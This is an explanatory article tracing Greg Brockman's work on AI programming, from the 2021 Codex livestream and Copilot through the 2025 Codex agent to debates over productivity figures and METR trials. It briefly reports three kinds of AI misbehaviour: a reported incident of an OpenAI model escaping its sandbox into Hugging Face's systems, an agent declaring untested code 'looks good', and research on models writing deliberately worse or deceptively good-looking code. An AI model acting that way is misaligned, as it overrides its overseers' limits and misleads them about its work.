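# Greg Brockman on AI and programming, from the 2021 Codex demo to coding agents

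## The 2021 Codex livestream and the launch of GitHub Copilot

Greg Brockman is a co-founder and the president of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In the summer of 2021, when he was its chief technology officer, he presented Codex, a language model trained on public source code that turned English instructions into programs. Codex first became public in June as the model behind GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool from GitHub, the Microsoft-owned website where programmers store and share code. In August, Brockman and two colleagues used a newer version on a livestream to build a small video game by describing it. OpenAI retired the model in March 2023, and in 2025 it gave the name Codex to a different product, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks by itself.

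### How programmers work, and how a model completes code

A programmer writes source code, which is a set of instructions, in a language such as Python or JavaScript, that a computer can carry out. Most programs use libraries, which are collections of code that other people have written, and APIs (application programming interfaces), which are fixed sets of commands through which one program can operate another. Programmers divide their code into functions, small named units that each do one job. They also write automated tests, small programs that check whether other code behaves as expected. A test for a function that adds 20% sales tax might pass it a price of 100 and check that it returns 120.

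On a team, a programmer who has written new code usually opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to the shared program. Automated tests run on the changes, and then a colleague evaluates them in a step called code review and may ask for corrections. When the reviewer is satisfied, someone merges the changes into the main code. The 2021 Codex model helped mostly with the first stage of this process, writing the code.

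A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the passage ends. If the text is the top half of a program, the likely continuation is the bottom half. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), the paper that introduced Codex and that Brockman co-wrote, gives a simple case. The prompt contained a function's name, a comment asking for a list with every element increased by 1, and two examples. The model supplied the missing line, `return [i + 1 for i in l]`.

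GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose language model of 2020, could write very simple programs, although nobody had trained it to. To make Codex, the team took GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and trained them further on 159 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public projects on GitHub. This training rewards a model for predicting the code that people wrote, good or bad. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), an early security study of Copilot, pointed out that such a model therefore gives the most likely completion, which is not necessarily the best one.

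### The Copilot preview and the objection to training on public code

GitHub released Copilot on 29 June 2021 as a technical preview with limited places. The tool worked inside the programmer's editor and used the code already there to suggest whole lines or functions, which the programmer could accept or ignore. GitHub advertised it as an "AI pair programmer", after the practice of two programmers working at one screen, and recommended it especially for Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Ruby and Go.

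The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for software that anyone may use, study, change and share, called Copilot "unacceptable and unjust" and invited papers on the questions it raised. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot AI Improved, Offered as API* quotes the Foundation's reasoning. Developers wanted to know whether training on their code counted as fair use, the American doctrine allowing some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Copilot's users might unknowingly infringe copyright if a suggestion reproduced someone's code. Even if all of this was legal, the Foundation thought it might be unfair for a proprietary software company to build a service on work that others had shared freely.

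OpenAI held that fair use covered the training. Chen and colleagues added that under 0.1% of the model's outputs appeared to match code in its training data, and that those matches were common expressions that recur in the language. That answers the worry about copied snippets reasonably well, but it doesn't address the complaint about fairness. When The Verge raised programmers' complaints with Brockman in August, he granted that "we do need this debate" and said that OpenAI would change some things in response. He also predicted "a lot of value for the ecosystem", but a programmer who objects to the use of her code without her consent has no particular reason to accept an argument from overall benefit.

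### The livestream of 10 August 2021

On 10 August OpenAI gave selected outside developers API access to an improved Codex model, and Brockman demonstrated it live with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Wojciech Zaremba, who led the Codex work. PC Gamer's *This AI tries to code whatever you tell it to, even videogames* describes the demonstration tool as having three windows, one for commands, one for the resulting code, and one that showed what the code did.

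The presenters started with the traditional first programming exercise, printing "Hello World". They then asked for five copies of the greeting, and then for "Hello World" with empathy. According to Visual Studio Magazine, the model produced the literal "Hello world with empathy", which got a laugh. Video Highlight's *OpenAI Codex Live Demo*, a machine-made summary of the video, gives a kinder greeting ("I hope you're having a great day"). But in the same summary the presenters later concede that the output fell short of what they wanted, so the magazine's version is very probably right. Next the model wrote Python code that produced a web page with the greeting, and the presenters started a web server and opened the page in a browser.

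The presenters then had the model email their viewers a greeting and the current price of Bitcoin through the mass-mailing service Mailchimp. They had prepared a wrapper, a short piece of code that reduced Mailchimp's API to a simple command and already contained their access key, and they pasted in three lines of plain documentation explaining how to use it. From that and an English request, the model wrote code that looked up the price and called the wrapper, and 1,472 emails went out, according to Video Highlight. Nobody typed a line of code on air, as Visual Studio Magazine reported, but the presenters had already done some of the programming before the broadcast by choosing which parts of Mailchimp to expose and describing them clearly.

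The game took about twelve minutes. The presenters put a silhouette of a person on the page, set its size and position, and asked for the left and right arrow keys to control it. The figure could move off the screen, so they told the program to check for this constantly and put it back. Another instruction removed the scroll bars, which were causing a flicker. They added an oversized boulder and asked for it to fall from the sky and reappear at the top after hitting the ground, but the model failed to do this. They remarked that a wrong answer carried no penalty, changed the instruction, and got a falling boulder. They then specified that losing should clear the screen and announce that the player got squashed. They also had the model add an encouraging message, for which it produced "You can do it!", and told it when to run the losing code.

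Here too, examples in the prompt helped the model. Each showed an instruction followed by the right code, one for Python and two for JavaScript. Because the model continues patterns, the examples made code the most likely thing to follow the next instruction.

The last demonstration connected speech recognition to Microsoft Word. The presenters had adapted a reference guide to Word's API for the model. The model received spoken requests as text, such as to remove the spaces at the start of each line or make every fifth line bold, and returned code that carried them out in the document. Sutskever called this "a taste of the future", in which people would operate all their software by telling it what to do.

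Visual Studio Magazine described the event as unrehearsed, and the visible failures partly support that, but Brockman had some practised phrases. In a separate demonstration for The Verge, he built a similar game and used nearly the same words to deal with the edge of the page. The reporter then suggested his own wording, "Make sure the person can't exit the page." It kept the figure on the page but also squashed it flat, and neither Brockman nor Zaremba could explain why. Brockman needed a few more tries to find a command without the side effect. This episode is probably better evidence of what a newcomer would have experienced in 2021 than anything in the broadcast, because the instruction came from someone who had not used the system before.

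Four years later, at the launch of the Codex agent, OpenAI's presenters described the 2021 model as their first demonstration of "what we would now call Vibe coding", according to Coconote's transcript, *Future of Software Engineering with Codex*. Vibe coding means making software by describing it to an AI and judging the result by using it, with little or no reading of the code. The boulder game fits this description well, though its presenters showed and discussed the code as they went.

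### Brockman's two parts of programming

Brockman thought such a tool would help programmers, not replace them. He told The Verge that programming has two parts. One is to "think hard about a problem and try to understand it", and the other is to map the small pieces of the problem to existing code, in a library, a function or an API. OpenAI (2021) made the same division in its launch post, which Brockman wrote with Zaremba, and called the mapping "probably the least fun part of programming (and the highest barrier to entry)". Codex did this part best. He expected the model to take away this drudge work, "multiply programmers", and let in people whom the work had kept out.

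Brockman was just as optimistic about jobs. In *OpenAI Is Making Coding As Easy As Talking to a Smart Speaker*, a column for Wired, Levy (2021) asked him whether a company with ten programmers could dismiss five, since Zaremba had said that programmers in OpenAI's tests worked more than twice as fast with Codex. Brockman replied that easier programming would lead people to write software for many more tasks, and that demand for programmers would rise. In his view, programmers would still have the conceptual work to do. "Programming is really about having a dream," he said.

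The argument was stronger than it may look now, because the model depended on a person to divide up the problem. Chen and colleagues tested this by chaining 13 simple text operations, such as converting text to lower case or deleting every third character, into longer and longer instructions. Each added step cut the success rate by a factor of roughly two to three. On that trend, a five-step instruction would succeed 16 to 81 times less often than a one-step instruction. The model also lost track of which operation applied to which variable. When told to subtract 4 from both x and w and return the product of four numbers, it did not subtract from w and multiplied only two of the numbers. The boulder game fairly illustrates Brockman's division of labour, since he and his colleagues split the game into pieces of about a sentence each and the model translated them.

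The two-part scheme leaves out the work of checking whether the translation is right. "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", which Brockman co-wrote, acknowledges this work more plainly than he did in interviews. Its economic appendix counts reviewing generated code as a cost that would remain even if the model were perfectly accurate. It also considers a bad outcome in which programmers use the model to produce "larger amounts of sloppier code" and seem more productive, while the hours saved in writing move to code review and testing. The appendix says that some programming jobs could be lost, or that engineers could simply become more efficient, and it calls the whole analysis highly preliminary.

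### HumanEval, and what a second try is worth

Chen and colleagues measured the model with HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems, some comparable to simple job interview questions. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, and so the training data, already held solutions to many published ones. Each problem comes with an average of 7.7 automated tests, and a program counts as correct only if it passes them all. With one attempt per problem, GPT-3 solved 0%, the largest Codex model solved 28.8%, and Codex-S, a variant with extra training on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7%. OpenAI released different versions with similar scores. Visual Studio Magazine gives 27% for the earlier one and 37% for the one in the livestream. The 37% is the share of benchmark problems solved, though Levy took it as the share of people's requests that Codex could carry out. The benchmark problems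 are short, self-contained and clearly worded, unlike many real requests.

These scores are history. A strong student fresh from an introductory course could be expected to beat the 2021 model, by the authors' own reckoning, and *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024) charts how far later models improved on HumanEval in the following years. The way of scoring has lasted better. It goes by the name pass@k, and it estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For each problem the researchers generate n programs, count the c programs that pass the tests, and compute

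pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn at random from the n are all wrong. The benchmark score is the average over all the problems.

A model's score on a problem can depend heavily on how many attempts it is allowed. Suppose it writes 10 programs and 3 are correct. For a single attempt, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For five attempts, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the programs, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them include only wrong programs, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

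On the full benchmark, allowing a hundred attempts per problem raised the largest Codex model's score from 28.8% to 70.2%, and Codex-S's from 37.7% to 77.5%. The higher scores depend on having a way to identify the correct program, which the automated tests provided in the experiment. When the researchers instead chose the program to which Codex-S gave the highest average probability per token, without running the tests, the score was 44.5%.

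A presenter demonstrating a game can check the generated code by watching the screen. If the boulder does not fall, he can reword the instruction and try again, so the audience sees something closer to pass@5 than to pass@1. A patient user building a game at home can do the same. Someone who asks for code to compute a payroll or store passwords often cannot, because the wrong program may run smoothly and look right. That person is likely to keep the first plausible answer.

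### Buggy prompts and insecure code

Chen and colleagues listed this kind of over-reliance among the main risks, especially for novices. They also found one reason to expect plausible but wrong code from the model, which is that buggy code is likely to be followed by more buggy code. They placed three solved examples before each HumanEval problem, using either correct solutions or solutions with subtle bugs, such as an off-by-one count. After the buggy examples, the model wrote worse code than it was capable of, and adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The gap between results after correct and buggy examples grew with the size of the model. They called this misalignment, meaning that a system can do what the user wants, and can tell that the user wants it, yet does something else. They did not expect serious harm from it in 2021, but they warned that a far more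 capable model, trained on users' approval, might produce code that looks good even on careful inspection and does something harmful.

Pearce and colleagues tested Copilot itself for a more ordinary kind of harm, security flaws. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, most of them based on a published list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, and had Copilot generate up to 25 completions of each. One program, for example, needed a database query, which a careless programmer might write in a way that let an attacker insert commands. After discarding completions that would not compile, they had 1,689 programs, which they checked with CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding security flaws, and by hand where CodeQL could not assess them. About 40% were vulnerable, as were 39% of the suggestions Copilot ranked first, so a top ranking did not indicate safer code.

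The 40% figure does not estimate the rate in everyday programming, because the researchers chose situations in which a naive solution would be insecure. They also did not check whether an attacker could exploit each flaw, and they gave no human programmers the same tasks for comparison. On the other hand, they marked a program as vulnerable only when the flaw was definite, and they looked only for the one weakness that each scenario targeted. A later study of code from real projects, by Fu and colleagues, found security issues in 24.5% of the JavaScript snippets that Copilot had generated, according to *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025).

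Pearce and colleagues also varied a single database task to see what affected the safety of Copilot's suggestions. Small changes to the comments could alter the safety of the top suggestion, but the code already in the file appeared to have the strongest influence. Copilot's suggestions were safe or vulnerable depending on whether the nearby queries were. Copilot also kept suggesting ways of protecting passwords that had once been standard but that experts had since abandoned. It did so because old projects on GitHub still used them.

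## The 2025 Codex agent and how it works

In March 2023, at the launch of OpenAI's model GPT-4, Brockman gave the model a hand-drawn sketch of a joke website and it wrote the code for a working version. In *#define AI Engineer* (Brockman, swyx and Huang, 2025), a conference interview with the podcaster swyx in June 2025, Brockman explained that his wife had made the drawing because the model could not read his handwriting. He said that he tests the general shape of a demonstration beforehand but avoids any that a single mistyped character would break. Swyx called the website the first vibe coding the world had seen. A month before the interview, when he opened the launch of the Codex agent, Brockman had said the same of the 2021 demonstration, which did come earlier.

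In an August 2025 interview, part of Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding*, Brockman recalled that GPT-4 was fluent but made mistakes; he said it "falls off the rails". He and his colleagues concluded that a model would become reliable only by trying out its ideas and learning from the results. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. Programming suited such models well because a computer can run code and show within seconds whether it fails.

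### From autocomplete to agent

A Copilot suggestion has to appear while the programmer is still typing, so a model that takes a minute to answer is unsuitable, however good the answer. Brockman and Thibault Sottiaux, the engineering lead for Codex, discussed this trade-off on the OpenAI Podcast in September 2025, according to Podfriend's description of the episode. Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, said that a model that can complete a line suits autocomplete, one that can reason for 30 seconds suits a question box beside the code, and one that can work for an hour needs a new kind of product. Shipper interviewed Brockman, Sottiaux and four others for his October 2026 article *How Codex Happened*, which 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026) summarises in Chinese.

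The podcast also covered the harness, the software that lets a language model act on a computer. The model itself only produces text. The harness describes the available tools to the model, such as commands for reading a file or running a test. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then generates the next step. Gabriel Chua, an OpenAI engineer quoted on his blog by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), describes an agent as the model plus the harness.

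In late 2024 several teams at OpenAI were building coding agents. Brockman and Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted an autonomous software engineer working alongside the company's teams, and OpenAI made this a main goal for 2025, according to *How Codex is built* (2026). Brockman told Shipper that the open question was where the agent should run. The options were the terminal (the window where programmers type commands), the code editor, or its own computer in the cloud.

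OpenAI first released a terminal version, Codex CLI, in April 2025. It is an open-source agent that runs on the programmer's own machine. One mode let it work without asking permission for each step but put tighter limits on what it could touch. Alexander Embiricos, a product manager on the team, said in Latent Space's *ChatGPT Codex* that the team then wanted to let a bigger model think for longer and do more without approvals, so they decided to give the agent its own computer. His colleague Josh Ma also wanted to run four or ten tasks at once, which is awkward on one laptop.

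### One bug, from request to pull request

On 16 May 2025, OpenAI launched the cloud agent on a livestream that Brockman opened and closed. Sottiaux started several tasks at once: explaining a codebase to a newcomer, finding and fixing a bug, and suggesting further tasks. In an earlier run, the agent had found that the code set one time limit to 120 and a similar one to 60, and Sottiaux told it to use 120.

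According to Coconote's transcript, the presenters closely followed one task involving a bug in Codex CLI itself. A user had reported that the tool's diff command, which shows file changes, gave an error when a filename contained special characters.

For each task, OpenAI's system creates a sandbox, a small simulated computer with its own files, memory and processor. It then loads the repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history, into it. The agent can run any command in the sandbox without affecting the user's machine. OpenAI trained the model on the same infrastructure, so the agent works under conditions it encountered in training.

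The agent began by reading AGENTS.md, a text file in which programmers leave instructions for agents. This one described the repository's layout and how to run its tests. It also included an instruction to make a picture out of text characters, and the agent printed a cat, which gave viewers a quick sign that it was following the file. A large repository can contain several such files. If they conflict, the standing instructions that OpenAI published with *Introducing Codex* (2025) give files deeper in the folders priority over those higher up, and a direct request from the user priority over both. The instructions also require the agent to run all the checks listed in the files after its last edit, even if it has only changed the documentation.

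Next the agent reproduced the bug by writing a short script, making a file with the kind of name the user had described, and running the code. It then edited the program, wrote and ran an automated test for the bug, and ran a linter, which checks code for style and common mistakes. Finally it committed the changes (saved them to the repository's history) and wrote a report that summarised the work and linked to the relevant lines of code and to the part of the command log where the test had passed.

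The presenters admitted that it was tricky to review the code so quickly on air, but the passing test gave them enough confidence to move on to a pull request. One guessed that the fix would have taken him at least half an hour. The test was decent evidence because it reproduced the situation in the user's complaint, but the agent had written both the fix and the test, so both could have reflected the same misunderstanding.

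In the 2021 boulder game demo, the presenters divided up the work and checked the results themselves. In the file-name task, the agent started from a bug report, broke the work into steps and did most of the checking.

### When the tests do not pass

Another presenter, a researcher on the team, opened a finished task whose code looked fine at first glance. The agent's report showed that the tests had not passed, apparently because the sandbox lacked a library the code needed. The researcher suggested rerunning the tests on her own computer and then fixing the sandbox's setup. She considered the agent at least as trustworthy as her human co-workers because she had no comparable record of what they did on a given day.

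Such a record is useful, but it covers only the checks that the agent managed to run. Alessio, one of the hosts of the Latent Space podcast, tried the new agent on a Ruby project on launch day. The agent could not work out how to run the tests, so it checked that the file was valid Ruby and, as he put it, "was like, looks good to me". A syntax check like that would catch a missing bracket but would have missed the file-name bug. Alessio's project did not yet have an AGENTS.md file, and he suspected that adding one would help.

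### How OpenAI trained codex-1

The agent used codex-1, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 trained further with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the better ones more likely. OpenAI used real coding tasks in a variety of environments and graded the whole job, from writing the code to passing tests and style checks. The presenters said the model's use of print debugging, the common habit of adding temporary lines that display what a program is doing, emerged from this training.

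Unlike the training of the 2021 model, this stage rewarded code that worked. Brockman told Latent Space that reinforcement learning can teach a behaviour from ten or a hundred tasks, while a model learning to predict text may need hundreds of thousands of examples. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing power, however, because the model may attempt a single task 10,000 times.

Embiricos pointed out that programmers would not merge many of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether an agent's code works, because their style does not fit the project. The team therefore also graded the model on following instructions and on picking up a project's style unprompted. They trained it to write short descriptions of its pull requests, since a reviewer with many agents at work has little time for each. Embiricos compared the reasoning model before this extra training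 to a brilliant new graduate, and the training to the first few years in a job.

### Limits at launch, and the remote co-worker

A task typically took 1 to 30 minutes. At launch the agent had no internet access while it worked, so it could use only the code in the repository and software the user had installed in advance. This made it safer to run unattended, but the agent could not download a missing library like the one in the researcher's example. From 3 June 2025, users could turn on internet access.

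OpenAI listed other limitations. The agent could not take images as input, although Brockman's demonstration two years before had started from a picture. Users could watch it work but could not correct it partway through, and handing over a task took longer than editing code interactively. OpenAI recommended giving several agents clearly defined tasks at the same time. Its own engineers mostly used the agent for repetitive work such as renaming things and writing tests, similar to the drudge work Brockman had wanted to remove in 2021.

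At the end of the livestream, Brockman said he wanted Codex CLI and the cloud agent to merge into a remote co-worker that has its own computer but can also look over the user's shoulder. A programmer going to lunch could ask it to finish a change, and the work would move to the cloud without interruption. He called it an intern, a mentor and a pair programmer. In June he told swyx that a user might eventually have 100,000 copies running, and that they should keep working while the user slept with the laptop closed. He expected interactive vibe coding to keep growing, but he thought agents working on their own would overtake it. He also expected these agents to take on jobs that few people enjoy, such as moving a company's old programs out of COBOL, a language from 1959.

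### Brockman's advice on repositories

Brockman told swyx that how a team structures its repository determines how much the team can get out of the agent. Most repositories suit human strengths. A programmer who has worked on a project for years remembers much of its design and can get by with sprawling code and few tests. He thought models could handle a wider variety of material than people but were worse at connecting deep ideas.

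He therefore recommended dividing programs into small, self-contained modules. An agent can change a small module without understanding how distant parts of the system depend on each other, while people decide how the modules fit together. In August he also stressed documenting what each module is for, because an agent new to the project can't learn what the team knows unless someone writes it down.

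The tests should be quick because Brockman guessed that a model would run them 100 or 1,000 times more often than a person. Ten runs would take 50 seconds with a five-second set of tests but 50 minutes with a five-minute set, which is longer than the agent's usual limit for a whole task.

Brockman offered no measurements to support this advice, and he acknowledged that most of it is ordinary good practice that people skip because they can manage without it. The advice is fairly safe to follow, since a tidy repository also helps human programmers. He also warned against spending too much time on the weaknesses of current models, which he expected to shrink a great deal within six months.

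### From cloud agent to part of ChatGPT

The cloud agent did well inside OpenAI and poorly outside it, according to 机器之心. Outside developers had to spend hours recreating their computer's software and settings in the cloud, and even a follow-up question started a new machine. OpenAI's staff already shared a standard setup, so the team didn't see the problem. Meanwhile, many developers had taken to Claude Code, an agent from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, released in February 2025. It ran in the terminal with the files and tools they already had, and they could interrupt it at any time. Mia Glaese, a researcher on the Codex team, told Shipper that the team had failed to go where its users were, and Embiricos conceded that the model had not been clever enough either. Brockman's remote co-worker may have been a sound long-term aim, but it didn't match what programmers wanted in the spring of 2025.

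Sottiaux took over the team and turned it towards local tools. By mid-September 2025 people could use the agent in the terminal, in a code editor or in the cloud, and could have it review pull requests on GitHub. It also had a new model, GPT-5-Codex, which Sottiaux said had worked for up to seven hours on complex refactoring tasks inside OpenAI. Shipper took longer to be convinced. He said in Every's *Why We Switched From Claude Code to Codex*, the day after GPT-5.5 came out, that Codex had been "trash" three to six months earlier, built for senior engineers and inclined to argue with its users.

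On 2 February 2026 OpenAI launched a desktop app for Codex, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models* (2026). The app had no code editor, so users directed the agent instead of changing the code by hand. Before the launch, Embiricos went round the office each day asking colleagues whether they had used it as their main tool. On 9 July OpenAI merged the app into a new ChatGPT desktop app, as it announced in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). It also introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks such as making spreadsheets and slides. Sottiaux explained in an interview, summarised in 龙's *Codex主管Tibo*, that ChatGPT Work runs the Codex harness on a virtual machine in the cloud. The merged app's identifier on macOS is still com.openai.codex.

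Users still could not move between laptop and cloud as easily as Brockman had described. According to an OpenAI explanation that Willison (2026) quoted and found unclear, cloud conversations with ChatGPT Work did not appear in the desktop version at launch, and desktop conversations stayed on the computer where they began. But working away from the desk had become practical. In one of Willison's *61 posts tagged “codex”* (2026), he is directing Codex from his phone when he needs to edit a file of login details without showing them to the model. He had Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, build a small web app for the job.

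## Brockman's predictions about automated programming, and the evidence

Brockman opened the May 2025 launch of the Codex agent by predicting that "by the end of 2025" software engineering would look "fundamentally different", according to Maginative's *Meet Codex*. He gave no measure of the change, such as a share of code or a saving in time, so almost any busy year could have satisfied the prediction. OpenAI's goal of building an agentic software engineer by the end of 2025 was more testable, but Brockman said in a podcast quoted by Latent Space that the company had to figure out what the goal meant after setting it.

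The prediction held up anyway. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later left and who coined the term vibe coding, called the hype about coding agents exaggerated in October 2025. By late January 2026 he wrote that Claude and Codex had crossed a threshold of coherence around December and caused a phase shift in software engineering. He called it easily the biggest change to how he coded in about two decades. His account is better evidence than Brockman's, because Karpathy had recently been a doubter and Brockman is president of OpenAI, which sells Codex. Brockman had also said in 2025 that the weaknesses of then-current models would shrink a great deal within six months, and on Karpathy's account that forecast was right too.

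In June 2025 Brockman predicted that agents working on their own would overtake interactive coding, but he gave no deadline. That month he cited about 24,000 Codex pull requests merged in a day in public GitHub repositories. By February 2026 Claude Code was writing about 4% of all commits on GitHub, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. These and other public counts cannot test the prediction because they do not separate code that agents wrote on their own from code written with a programmer steering. Codex recovered in 2025 by moving towards tools that people could interrupt, which is some evidence against the prediction, at least on timing.

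### The targets for 31 March 2026

In February 2026 Brockman wrote on X that tools like Codex had improved markedly since December. Engineers at OpenAI had told him that they once used Codex mainly for automated tests, but that it now wrote essentially all their code and did much of their debugging and operations work. He gave two targets for 31 March. The first was that OpenAI's staff should turn first to an agent, instead of an editor or terminal, for any technical task. The second was that the default way of using agents should be one the company had explicitly evaluated as safe, but productive enough that most work needed no extra permissions.

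These are the most testable of his claims because they have a deadline and apply to one company. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether it met the targets. The closest evidence on the first target is about how widely its staff use Codex. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026), an interview published on 1 July, he said that Codex had basically the same level of use inside OpenAI as Slack, the messaging service the company relies on. At an event in July, OpenAI (2026) presented a study in which its economists found that more than 95% of staff used Codex in a given month. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, gives the figure as 98%, up from roughly 40%, and stresses that all the numbers come from OpenAI.

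The adoption figures are probably right, since a company can count the users of its own product fairly easily. But they are a poor test of the target, because a person can use Codex every month and still open the editor first. The economists also said that use among researchers and engineers was close to its ceiling by the end of 2025, before Brockman published his targets.

There is even less evidence on the second target. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, the interviewer pressed him about an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The incident apparently didn't happen during an employee's ordinary coding session, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI met the target. But it is a reason to want evidence beyond the company's word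 that a default is safe.

### What the 80% figure measures

In April 2026, Brockman gave figures for the December change. In Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, the text of a Big Technology podcast interview, he said that AI had gone from being able to do "like 20% of your tasks to like 80%". On 30 April, at the investment firm Sequoia Capital's AI Ascent conference, he said that over December the tools had gone from "writing 20% of your code to writing 80% of your code", according to the transcript *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026). A third version appeared in The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026).

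Unlike the podcast version, which is about what AI can do, the Sequoia version is about what it actually does. Brockman was speaking to an audience of mostly startup founders, so "your code" meant their code at least as much as OpenAI's. Asked on the Knowledge Project podcast how much of OpenAI's own code AI writes, he answered that "it's hard to know what percent is not", according to Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*. This suggests that the share was very high and that OpenAI had no precise count.

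Even a precise figure for the company's code would be ambiguous. The Next Web points out that 80% could mean AI wrote 80% of the lines that programmers commit, or that it plays some part in 80% of the coding work, including suggestions that people then rewrite. The outlet thinks Brockman's podcast answer fits the second reading better.

The 80% can't be compared directly with Brockman's statement of June 2025 that Codex wrote a "low double digit" percentage of OpenAI's pull requests entirely by itself, because a share of code is different from a share of pull requests. Suppose a team merges ten pull requests of 100 lines each. If AI writes 80 lines of each, it has written 80% of the code but no entire pull requests. If it writes eight entire pull requests and people write the other two, both measures are 80%. The June figure also left out the other AI tools that OpenAI's programmers were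 using. AI's share clearly rose a lot in between, but nobody can work out how much from these two numbers.

Brockman's evidence for a sudden jump was mostly anecdotal. For years he had tested models by asking for a website that had taken him months to build when he was learning to program. During 2025 this took about four hours and several prompts, and in December a model did it in one attempt. He also described a systems engineer who gave a model the design for a complicated optimisation and went to sleep, expecting to give the work to his team the following week. By morning the model had written the program, measured where it was slow and improved it several times. But at Sequoia, Brockman said this engineer had got no value from any model up to GPT-5.3, which came out in February 2026. For him the change came after December, so the move from 20% to 80% is better read as a rough average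 than as every programmer's experience that month.

### From a share of code to a gain in output

Even if AI wrote all the code, a sceptic could still say that output had not risen, because a programmer may spend as long explaining the task and correcting the result as she once spent writing the code. The agent may also write more lines than the job needs, which raises its share of the code without helping anyone.

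The sceptics also object to the source of Brockman's figure. OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026 and was considering a stock market listing at up to $1 trillion, and The Next Web notes that claims about productivity help to justify such sums. It also cites machine learning engineer Han-Chung Lee, who argues that companies produce their internal productivity figures to hit adoption targets that nobody outside can audit. These are good reasons to look for evidence from outside OpenAI, though they don't make the figure false.

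A made-up example shows how a large gain in coding can become a modest gain overall. Suppose coding takes 30 hours out of every 100 in a programmer's job, and an agent makes it five times faster. The 30 hours become 6, the job takes 76 hours, and the programmer works 100/76, or 1.32, times as fast. If she also needs 10 extra hours to review what the agent wrote, the job takes 86 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.16. In general,

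speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s + r)

where p is the share of time that went on coding, s is how many times faster coding becomes, and r is the extra review as a share of the original time. Even if coding took no time at all and needed no extra review, the speed-up in this example could not exceed 1/0.7, or 1.43.

Kwa, a METR researcher whose colleagues partly disagree with him, makes a similar argument about research. Faster coding lets a team test more ideas, but it finds good ones about as often as before. If the work besides coding is a strict bottleneck, extra code soon stops helping.

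Brockman can reasonably reply that the example assumes the job stays the same. Agents now do some of the debugging and operations work that used to fall in the other 70 hours. They also run in parallel. According to OpenAI's economists, about 10% of Codex users at the company had more than ten agents working at once at some point in a given week. Some of the work would not have been done at all without agents. When the economists received around 500 research proposals in one spreadsheet, their chief of staff, who had no programming experience, used Codex to turn it into a website where reviewers could read and score them. Nobody would have hired a programmer to build that site, so there was no coding time to reduce, and the formula doesn't count the gain.

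### METR's trials with experienced developers

The best-known experiment on the question predates all of this. Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers choose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 2% to 39%. METR (2025) thought the more robust lesson was that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up, although people often cite the study as proof that AI slows programmers down. The lesson about estimates is more relevant here, since much of Brockman's case consists of engineers describing their own experience.

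METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR estimates that AI cut time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, it estimates a cut of 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, estimates a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, and of 5% to 25% depending on the context.

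Developers had come to like AI tools, and some refused to join the second trial if they had to do half their work without them. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that would benefit most from AI. Participants who ran several agents at once also struggled to report how long each task had taken. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimate, but that the data were only very weak evidence of its size.

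Brockman's December claim has therefore not been properly tested. The data come from late 2025, so they provide little evidence about the models that he and Karpathy credited with the change. They do, however, make it unreasonable to keep quoting the 19% slowdown as a fact about current tools.

METR (2026) also ran a survey in May 2026, in which respondents thought AI made them a median of three times faster but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. The 30-hour example would lead one to expect a gap in that direction. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

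### Longer tasks and faster research

Tests of the models themselves give Brockman stronger support. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. These results fit well with Brockman's general picture of AI moving from finishing a line to finishing a project.

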